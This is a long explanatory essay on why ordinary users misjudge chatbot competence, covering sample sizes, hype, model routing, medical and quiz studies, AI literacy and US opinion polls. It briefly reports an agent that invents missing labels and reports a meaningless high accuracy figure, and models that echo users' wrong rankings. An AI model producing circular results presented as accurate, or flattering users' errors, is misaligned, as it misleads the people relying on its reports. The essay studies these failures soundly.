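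This carry-over seems to conflict with the earlier finding that most answers don't affect beliefs about unrelated questions. But Vafa and colleagues showed people only one answer, from an unnamed model. An answer about a sitcom may be too little to change someone's estimate of the model's arithmetic. People can form an overall impression of an assistant after seeing ten of its answers. Ruth's situation is closer to the ten-answer experiment, because she uses one app for her bills, her history questions and her riddles.

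### Predicting choices instead of right answers

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* measured a different kind of generalisation, about decisions that have no single right answer, such as how much money to share with a stranger. In January 2025, 300 people made nine such decisions for themselves, then predicted the average choice GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. They earned a bonus for each prediction that was close enough.

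| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of getting back three times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two thirds of the group's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

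People also based their predictions on their own choices. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average in the first decision predicted that GPT-4o would give away about 3.5 more. In a follow-up with 300 new participants, people projected their own choices onto other humans about as much, but their average predictions about humans were much more accurate. Participants with more AI experience did not make better predictions about GPT-4o, which suggests that ordinary use may not correct the error.

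The experiment can't show whether people overrate an AI's competence, since giving away 49 tokens is no more correct than giving away 27, but it is relevant to delegation. The researchers prove mathematically that if users expect an AI to choose as people do, a small improvement in the AI can leave them worse off, because they then hand over decisions that they should still make themselves. As in the calculus example, users make worse decisions about when to rely on the AI after it improves.

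### Why everyday questions stop separating models

Even a user who generalised perfectly would learn little from questions that every good model gets right. Suppose Ruth's old model answers 97% of her everyday questions correctly and a new one answers 99%. The new model makes a third as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal over a year. But if she asks each model only 20 questions, she may well see no mistakes from either.

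Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of marked questions each model needs:

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two success rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For success rates of 97% and 99%, each model needs about 770 marked questions. For rates of 20% and 60%, which two models might have on hard tasks, each model needs about 23 questions.

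The formula assumes the two models get separate sets of questions. Giving both the same questions can reduce the number needed, because only the questions on which they differ matter. But even if the new model got right everything the old one did, Ruth would still need about 400 questions, and she would have to know the answers.

Leading models are already in this range. On Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, the five best models scored within about 2 points of each other on single attempts. When a question counted only if the model answered it correctly every time, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, but ordinary users rarely repeat their questions often enough to see this difference.

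In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and were not going to get much better at it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He added that models were still improving rapidly in general. At the time, some critics saw the company's new model, GPT-5, as a sign that progress was slowing.

Altman had an interest in both claims. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* says OpenAI invited the reporters to dinner a week after the GPT-5 launch set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, and was "clearly doing damage control". Altman also expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. If chat had little room left for improvement, users' disappointment would be weak evidence about progress elsewhere, and the spending could still make sense.

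The sample-size calculation supports a narrower version of the remark, that everyday chat no longer shows most users how much models differ. It doesn't rule out improvement in everyday answers. Claude Fable's score for getting easy questions right every time rose by 24 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, but someone who asked each version a few questions could easily have missed the change.

Harder questions can make the differences visible again. In December 2025, *Studying the Frontier*, from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), compared votes on general prompts with votes on the hardest prompts from expert users. On general prompts, Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which means it would win about 51% of their contests. On expert prompts, Opus was 105 points ahead and would win about 65%.

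Experts may also be better judges than other users, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from harder questions and how much from better judgement.

### When a small sample is informative

A user who tests a model on hard problems from her own field can have both advantages. An immigration lawyer, for example, might pick five difficult cases she has closed and ask a chatbot how it would have argued them. If a weaker model would get 20% of such cases right and a stronger one 60%, three right answers out of five are 6.75 times as likely to come from the stronger model. That result should raise a 50% estimate that she is using the stronger model to 87%. Five right answers to five everyday questions, which the weaker model would get right 97% of the time and the stronger one 99%, should raise the same estimate to only 53%.

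She can do better still by choosing the cases before she sees any answers and counting every failure. She should also avoid cases with published decisions, because the model may have been trained on them or could find them on the web.

The lawyer's knowledge of her field can also help her after the test. In Gans's model, users who can tell how uncertain the AI is on a particular question benefit from using it even in fields where other users would do better to avoid it. The lawyer may notice that the chatbot argues asylum appeals well but does badly on cases that involve two countries' laws, and use it only for the appeals.

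She can infer much less from her five cases about tax law, and even less about medicine. If she expects an AI's abilities to be as highly correlated as participants in the trivia experiment expected, she will apply her verdict too widely. She is also a novice outside her own field, so she can't easily discover the mistake.

A handful of hard cases also cannot show how often the chatbot fails at routine work, such as copying dates from scanned passports. If the lawyer checked 30 visa forms it had filled in and found no mistakes, its error rate could still be nearly 10%. She would need to check about 300 forms without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong.

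## Expectations, model versions and the user's own part in the result

Even someone who has checked 300 answers can be wrong about what produced them. Suppose Ruth gets a vague answer about her hospital bill and decides AI is overrated. The answer may have disappointed her only because a friend had promised something brilliant. It may have come from a weak model in an app that also offers a strong one. Or Ruth may have left out the billing codes, so no model could have done much better.

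### What people hear beforehand

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, separated a model's reputation from its quality by misleading some participants about which model they were using. The 162 participants, all online workers in the United States, each used one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page first introduced the model with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third, the "oversold" group, read about a better model from the same company, and the "undersold" group read about a worse one.

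Everyone then did three tasks with the model, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters. The best entry in each task won $10.

Before the tasks, oversold participants rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.33 for those who had read a true description and 4.79 for undersold participants. Afterwards, oversold participants lowered their ratings and undersold participants raised theirs. The less accurate the description had been, the more people changed their ratings. Both groups' ratings became more realistic, but some of the gap between them remained.

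After three tasks, participants whose model had been oversold still had a higher opinion of it than those whose model had been undersold, even though the oversold models were worse on average. A company's best model can't be oversold and its worst can't be undersold, so two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest of the three models and two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest.

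Perfect reasoners might have ended up in the same position. Suppose a woman reads a glowing description of a weak model and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is strong, while a man reads a discouraging description of a strong model and puts the chance at 20%. If the tasks then give each of them evidence that favours the truth by 3 to 1, her estimate falls to 57% and his rises to 43%. Both have moved in the right direction, but she still thinks more of her weak model than he does of his strong one. A second round of equally good evidence would reverse the order, to 31% and 69%. Morabito and colleagues stopped after one session, so their experiment can't show whether real users' ratings would also reverse.

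They also had GPT-5 score the finished pictures, messages and acronyms. Better models led to better work, and the description made no detectable difference to quality. But the quality of people's work had almost no connection with how their opinion of the model changed:

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Correlation with change in rated intelligence |
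|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Growth in confidence at doing the tasks with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither correlation in the first row was statistically significant. People thought better of a model when it met their expectations or when they came to feel more capable while using it.

The first row is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5's scores agreed only loosely with human raters' scores (a correlation of about 0.3), and the human raters agreed with one another no better. Scores that noisy could hide a real connection between quality and opinion. The last row is also less surprising than it looks, because saying that a model exceeded your expectations is nearly the same as saying that your opinion of it went up. Each participant used only one model, so nobody had another model's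 work to compare it with, and all the models are now outdated.

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. That goes too far where voters don't know which models they are comparing, since a model's reputation can't influence a vote unless something in the answer reveals which model wrote it.

Expectations may also change the evidence people collect. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent many short messages in quick succession, as if they expected the model to have the answer. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and more often built on the model's suggestions. Their acronyms were also less like the model's wording. Some of the difference may come from the models, because the oversold group mostly had weaker ones and so had more reason to ask again.

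A blind comparison can remove the influence of reputation. If Ruth wants to know whether a much-praised new chatbot is better than her old one, her sister could ask both ten questions and show her the answers without the chatbots' names. If Ruth had no preference, she would have only about a 5% chance of choosing the new chatbot eight or more times. Like a leaderboard vote, though, the test would show only which answers she likes.

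### The model that answered

Users also make mistakes about which model they are judging. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that many people probably didn't realise that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and he took it to be a GPT-4o-era model. He thought the mistake was natural because an AI that people can talk to seems like it should be the cleverest. OpenAI later moved voice conversations to a newer model, but the "seventeen" clip came from the same kind of mismatch.

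An app that sends questions to different models makes this harder, because two people can use the same app and get very different results. Suppose an app sends simple-looking questions to GPT-6 Luna and the rest to GPT-6.2 Astra, and each model is right as often as it was on single attempts in the test by Kelly and colleagues (74.8% and 97.8%). Someone whose questions look simple 90% of the time would get right answers 77.1% of the time, while someone whose questions look simple only 10% of the time would get them 95.5% of the time. If they compared their experiences, each might think the other was exaggerating.

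Users can make their reports of AI errors easier to check by noting the model's name, the date, the type of account and the settings. "ChatGPT got my bill wrong" gives too little information for someone else to repeat the test. The app's menu or the company's release notes are better sources for the model version than the chatbot itself. The user can then put the same question to the strongest model available to them. If that model gets it right several times running, the first failure was specific to the weaker model rather than true of AI in general.

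### Two groups of users

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, thought that differences like these had split public opinion. In a post that Willison quoted in April 2026, he described two groups of people talking past each other.

The first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and laughed at its mistakes. The second paid for the best agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. Karpathy thought both groups were reporting accurately. The free voice mode did fumble silly questions, and the best version of Codex could work on its own for an hour and coherently reorganise a large program.

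He gave two reasons why progress had been so much faster in technical work than in writing or advice. Software can check the answers during training, and technical work is worth more to business customers, so the companies put more of their staff on it.

This is an informed observation about the people Karpathy saw online. He didn't survey anyone or estimate the size of either group. The groups also differ in both model and task, since one used weak models for everyday questions and the other used strong models for technical work. To find out which difference matters more, a researcher would also need to study people who program with a weak free model and people who ask the best model for recipes and help with letters.

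If the model matters most, a month's subscription might change a sceptic's mind. But if the task matters most, the sceptic could pay for the best model and notice little improvement, because everyday questions seldom show the difference between a good model and a better one. To see it, Ruth would have to give the model work that a weaker one can't do, and she may not have any.

Karpathy's second group has good evidence about its own work, because programmers can run the code and see what happens. But they can infer little from that evidence about whether an agent can read an X-ray.

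### Models that the public can't try

Some models aren't available to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic disclosed an internal model that was noticeably better at many of the company's own tasks. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agent work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. The improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, two earlier Anthropic models. In November 2026 Axios reported a larger gap, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones.

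A company can also withhold some of a model's capabilities from the public. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first give only trusted testers the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A member of the public who asked such a model to find a weakness in a computer system and got a refusal or a poor answer might conclude that it couldn't do the job. But the response would reflect the company's restrictions, and the model might be much more capable.

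So a conversation with a public chatbot can show that AI is able to do something, but it is poor evidence that no AI can. Checking the version doesn't help, and people outside the companies mostly have to rely on what the companies disclose. Goldman's advice to look for interests is hard to apply to these disclosures. Axios describes both firms as trying to persuade investors that business is strong while assuring governments that their models are safe. A powerful secret model might please investors and alarm governments, so it is unclear whether a company would gain more by exaggerating or understating the model's abilities.

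### A model alone and a model with a user

Users also contribute to the results they judge. The clearest evidence is from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared what models could do alone with what people managed when using them.

Three doctors wrote ten short medical cases, such as a sudden terrible headache, and agreed on which of five courses of action was right for each, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were the patient, choose what to do and name the conditions they had in mind. Some discussed the case with one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a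 search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the full text of a case straight to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The conversations show where the rest went:

| Stage | How often at least one relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
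| Model given the full case | 94.9% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the drop occurred before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least another 31 occurred afterwards. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant left important information out of the first message, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little room to suggest anything else.

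The second loss happened because people had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants' final lists were shorter, but only 38.7% of the conditions on them were relevant, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

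The models also contributed to the failures. Two people sent a model nearly the same description of a bleed on the brain, and one got advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Patients don't have to know which symptoms matter when they see a doctor, because the doctor asks. Better questions from a model could recover some of what the participants left out.

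People using a model were significantly less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, which had no model, and about equally good at choosing what to do. Even alone, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them.

Judged by the first row of the table, these models look nearly perfect, and judged by the last, they look worse than a search engine. The first figure is closer to a measure of competence, while the last describes what an untrained person is likely to get out of the model. Exam results were a poor guide to how well people did with the models. In several instances, a model correctly answered more than 80% of licensing-exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching case. When a model played the patient in place of the participants,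 these simulated patients did better than real people, and their results hardly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. The participants weren't ill or frightened, and had only a small payment at stake. When tested alone, the models had the unusual advantage of a complete description that doctors had revised until the right action was clear, which nobody at home has. Newer models would probably score higher alone, but the researchers thought it unclear whether people using them would do better too.

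Other studies have found similar losses. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students answered quiz questions with ChatGPT's help. In 21% of attempts, they took the chatbot's advice and still didn't get the right answer. In another 15%, they ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong. This was more common than following a wrong suggestion.

Users' own mistakes can also make an AI's advice worse. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied longer conversations in which people proposed their own rankings while solving a problem. Errors in these rankings carried over into the AI's answers, which made the advice worse and lowered people's final results. A user might then blame the AI for a mistake they introduced, or take its agreement as confirmation.

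Ruth can repeat the task to test whether the way she asked contributed to a bad answer. In a new conversation, she could copy both lines of the bill with their codes, leave out her suspicions and ask what other information would help. If the answers are much better, the way she first asked was part of the problem. She should try each version of the question more than once, because a single improvement could be luck.

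### How people rate their own results

People could more easily divide the credit between themselves and the AI if they knew how well they had done. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, at least once on each question. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

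Participants also overrated ChatGPT, which averaged 13.7 on its own, slightly more than the people using it. On average, they thought it would have scored 17.7. The spread of their answers suggests that a few people typed impossible numbers, which may have distorted that estimate. But the higher-scoring half of participants, none of whom seem to have done so, still put ChatGPT's score at 18. People who overestimate a joint result may therefore be overestimating the AI, themselves or both.

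A second experiment with 452 people offered a reward for accurate estimates and included a group that worked without AI:

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 |

People who used ChatGPT and people who didn't both overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points. ChatGPT raised people's scores, and their estimates rose by about as much, so the error stayed the same size. This comparison doesn't support the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which the Finnish research institute HIIT gave its account of the work.

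The best-known finding is about AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it well. One of the researchers, Robin Welsch, told HIIT that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In both experiments, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlations were only about 0.2, so claimed understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Links with the other kinds of AI literacy were even weaker. Participants also rated their own literacy, and a person who overrates their test score may overrate their knowledge of AI for the same reason. The result is therefore better evidence that feeling well informed about AI doesn't prevent overconfidence than that learning about AI causes it.

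Bad advice can raise confidence too. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Capraro and colleagues, who deliberately chose a model that usually got their questions wrong. Access to the model cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% while their confidence doubled. Paying people for right answers raised accuracy only to 16%. Because the researchers chose a poor model, the experiment doesn't show how often people get bad advice.

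People who see only the finished work also have trouble separating the user's competence from the AI's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a beginner's essay written without AI usually reads like one, so readers can tell roughly how much the writer knows. With AI, a beginner can hand in work that looks like an expert's, because the system supplies part of the competence. A teacher might then credit the student with the chatbot's knowledge, and an employer might credit the chatbot with corrections that a careful employee made.

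### Does teaching people about AI help?

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether explaining ChatGPT to users helps them judge it better. The participants were 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent a little over four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The others read only a short general introduction. All of them then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and four of the recommendations were wrong.

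| Group | Accepted correct recommendations | Accepted wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 81% | 56% |
| Full text | 63% | 49% |

Students who had read the full text rejected significantly more correct recommendations than those who had read the short introduction. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Students given the short introduction were 1.45 times as likely to accept a correct recommendation as a wrong one, compared with 1.3 times for those given the full text. If anything, the full text made students more suspicious in general without making them better at spotting mistakes.

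The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a useful drop in how often they accepted wrong answers. Half the recommendations were wrong, a far higher share than most people would get from a modern chatbot. But TRR 318, a German research centre, reports similar findings by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, who had people classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

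Longer and more practical teaching has done better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a study of 116 students aged 13 to 15. The workshop improved how students questioned and judged a model's answers during a science task. Students' descriptions of their own skill with AI did not predict how well they did, which is another reason to be careful with the self-ratings that Fernandes and colleagues used. Koyuturk and colleagues' training made the AI less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking, presumably because people asked better questions, but it didn't stop users' errors from affecting the advice.

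Knowing about AI also can't replace knowing the subject. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI. In one version, experience in the field helped, but the tutors were still wrong on 66% of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5% for the lay participants.

### Professionals working with an agent

The same problem becomes more serious when an agent does a whole piece of work. In the October 2026 study *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. Some of the professionals were data scientists, and others were designers, product managers or software engineers.

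The data didn't record who had left, a trap that the instructions pointed out. An agent that isn't told how to handle this tends to invent the missing information. It might, for example, label people who work long hours as likely to leave, then "predict" that label from their working hours and report an accuracy of over 90%. The figure is meaningless because the model is only recovering a rule the agent made up. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this kind of flaw.

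A manager who saw only the accuracy figure would think the agent was remarkably good at predicting resignations. Many participants were not much better able to judge it. After 30 minutes, the 12 who knew less about data science had finished more of the task than the eight who knew more. But they scored only 22% on questions about what they had built, compared with 51% for the more expert group, and none of them noticed that their model was circular. Two designers handed in complete work but couldn't answer any of the questions. Experts didn't always understand their results either. One data scientist passed everything to several agents at once and ran out of time before reading the result.

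Participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but the researchers didn't rate their work any higher. If someone had asked the participants how good the agent was, the most enthusiastic reports might have come from people whose results were no better than anyone else's.

The study included only 20people from one company, so it is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them, and Ma and colleagues present it that way. Participants who understood their work well finished an average of 30% of it within the time limit, compared with 76% for the rest. Job applicants normally had several days for this task, and the careful participants might have caught up with more time.

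Before recruiting anyone, the researchers gave the agent the written task in a single prompt, with no further help, and it produced the circular model. That result is a baseline for separating the agent's contribution from the participant's. If a participant's work avoided the error, their guidance was probably the reason, whereas work that contained it showed that they had failed to catch a mistake the agent makes by default. An employer who wants to know what an agent can do could run the same test several times before looking at what a skilled employee achieved with it.

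## What these judgements do to public opinion and policy debate

Ruth will probably never test an AI as carefully as that employer could, but a pollster may call her, and she can vote. If millions of people judge AI as she does, their judgements could affect which laws pass and which warnings politicians take seriously. Whether they do depends partly on how many people have had such conversations.

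### Who uses chatbots, and how people think they work

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them every day. The most common purpose was looking for information (42%), and 20% had asked for medical advice. ChatGPT was the most popular, with 44% of adults using it, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude.

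So about half of American adults had no conversations of their own to judge from. Their opinions must come from the news, other people or AI they see elsewhere, such as the summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of adults read. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found much higher use in *Human Purpose in Peril*, where 65% of adults said in May that they had used a large language model in the past week. Three months of growth can hardly explain the difference, which probably has more to do with how the questions were worded and how participants were recruited.

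In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, surveyed people about what happens when they ask ChatGPT a question. In the survey, 45% said it looks up an exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and only 28% chose the right answer, that it predicts which words come next.

Someone who believes a chatbot looks up its answers in a database has a reason to trust a fluent answer, since somebody must have put it there, and a reason to doubt that a chatbot could discover anything new. But the survey didn't test whether people with this wrong theory are worse at predicting what a chatbot gets right, and the experiments on AI literacy give little reason to think that a short explanation would help them.

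### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the public's expectations of AI with those of Anthropic staff. According to a Korean-language account of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers in August 2026 surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff from every department. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

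The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but very different ones about 2030:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could do four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | More than half |
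| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last only those who use AI at work.

The public and insiders disagree much more about AI's future than about its present. This doesn't fit well with the common explanation that the public doesn't know what AI can do and would agree with insiders if it did. If that were the reason, they should disagree about the present, because insiders spend all day with the technology and the public mostly doesn't. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, so many people have noticed that it is changing.

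The agreement about the present is weaker evidence of public knowledge than it looks. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded these answers from the results. If a similar share answered "don't know" to the question about Nobel-level discoveries, only 31% to 34% of everyone asked expected one by 2030. Averages can also be right when the beliefs behind them are wrong. In the maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people's average estimate of ChatGPT's score was almost exactly right, though they misjudged which questions it would fail. Two groups can also agree about what AI does now because both are making the same mistake.

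The adults in Anthropic's survey also came from an online panel that anyone could join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes such polls from its comparison of AI surveys. One such poll had found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew, which recruits its panel at random, found 3%.

Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ because they have had different experiences of AI's capabilities. Anthropic's staff have seen a series of models, including some the public hasn't, and it takes at least two observations to estimate a rate of change. But people who expect little from AI seldom apply for jobs at Anthropic, and those who work there have money and reputations that depend on its progress. The survey can't separate what staff have learned from what they believed when they arrived.

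News may also affect what people expect of AI. When the polling company asked the public again in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The surveys don't show that this caused the rise, but few people could have changed their minds about Nobel-level discoveries because of everyday conversations with a chatbot.

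The researchers also used an economic model to convert each person's answers into a forecast of US economic growth in 2030. The median forecast was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. People base those beliefs partly on their own work, where they sometimes misjudge the time saved. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people still have no easy way to know how long a task would have taken without them.

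Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Much of their disagreement about the economy therefore seems to come from different beliefs about how competent and useful AI is.

### Worry is a poor measure of belief in AI's abilities

In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

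Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random and asked about AI in different ways. The wording affected the answers, but more people were negative than positive in every survey. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm and 34% chose good.

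Worry about AI doesn't by itself show how capable people think it is. One person may worry that their doctor will rely on a chatbot they consider stupid, while another may worry that chatbots are clever enough to replace them. In the survey by Rainie and Anderson, 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks", which is a worry about competent AI. In Pew's survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, which could happen whether or not the AI is competent.

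The most alarming figure has the same problem. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But someone who is "somewhat concerned" may put the risk at one in a thousand or one in three, and may have picked up the concern from a news story without forming any view of what the systems can do.

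A politician who hopes to reassure voters by showing them how good AI is may therefore make some of them more worried, and showing them how bad it is could make others more worried too.

### Does using AI change people's views?

People who use AI more also trust it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives the results of a survey of 1,090 US adults in November 2025:

| Personal use of AI | Trust its information at least somewhat | Think AI will make society better |
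|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 66% |
| Weekly | 73% | 50% |
| Occasional | 56% | 30% |
| Never | 20% | 19% |

NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but its figures would look the same if people who already trusted AI were the ones who chose to use it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that Gallup found a similar pattern in 37 countries. Diego-Rosell told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs". Education and income could also explain part of the pattern, since NORC found that people with more education and higher incomes trusted AI more.

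Changes over time might help to settle the question. Between August and November 2025, NORC found more people using AI but no more optimism about its effect on society. This is little evidence against the familiarity theory, because the share who never used AI fell by only 4 percentage points. Even if every new user had become as optimistic as the group they joined, overall optimism would have risen by little more than 1 point, too little for a poll of this size to detect.

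Longer trends are harder to reconcile with the idea that using AI makes people favourable to it. In Pew's surveys, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by more than five to one in 2026. Adults under 30 are more likely than older ones to expect AI to harm society, although younger people use chatbots more. Gallup found that 68% of Americans who use AI daily were worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Use may still make people more favourable than they would otherwise have been, but bad news may outweigh the effect.

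These surveys were also poorly suited to measuring how conversations affect beliefs about competence. Gallup asked whether people trusted AI to give accurate information, which is closer to a question about reliability than about the most a system can do. Gallup and NORC grouped people by how often they used AI, so a daily user of a weak free model counted the same as a daily user of the best agent. There is little research on whether paid access changes people's beliefs about AI's abilities or their views on policy. To test this, a researcher could give a random half of a few thousand volunteers a year's subscription to the strongest available model and ask everyone the same questions before and after.

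### From a conversation to a political argument

Politicians use chatbots too, and some have said what they think of them. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told PoliticsHome that ChatGPT could be "a very good tutor" on subjects that people struggle to understand in depth. Two months later New Scientist published some of Kyle's exchanges with ChatGPT, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. He had asked what antimatter was, which podcasts he should appear on and why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI.

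Kyle praised the chatbot on subjects where users are least able to check its answers. The praise was probably deserved for antimatter, because thousands of textbooks explain it. The question about small businesses is more like Ruth's question about her bill. Several answers would sound right, and Kyle would need an economist to know which one was. His department said the chatbot did not replace advice from officials.

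Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Those are sensible questions to ask a source that tends to agree with its user. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, objected that people "didn't vote for ChatGPT", and warned that relying on it for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it. She was describing how people judge a chatbot's general competence from a few good answers. Neither the British case nor the Swedish one shows that a chatbot's answer changed a policy.

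A single impressive performance is sometimes enough to support a claim about AI. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. The recording was enough to show that a machine could already produce a convincing fake of a senator, but it would have been poor evidence that ChatGPT knew much about regulating AI.

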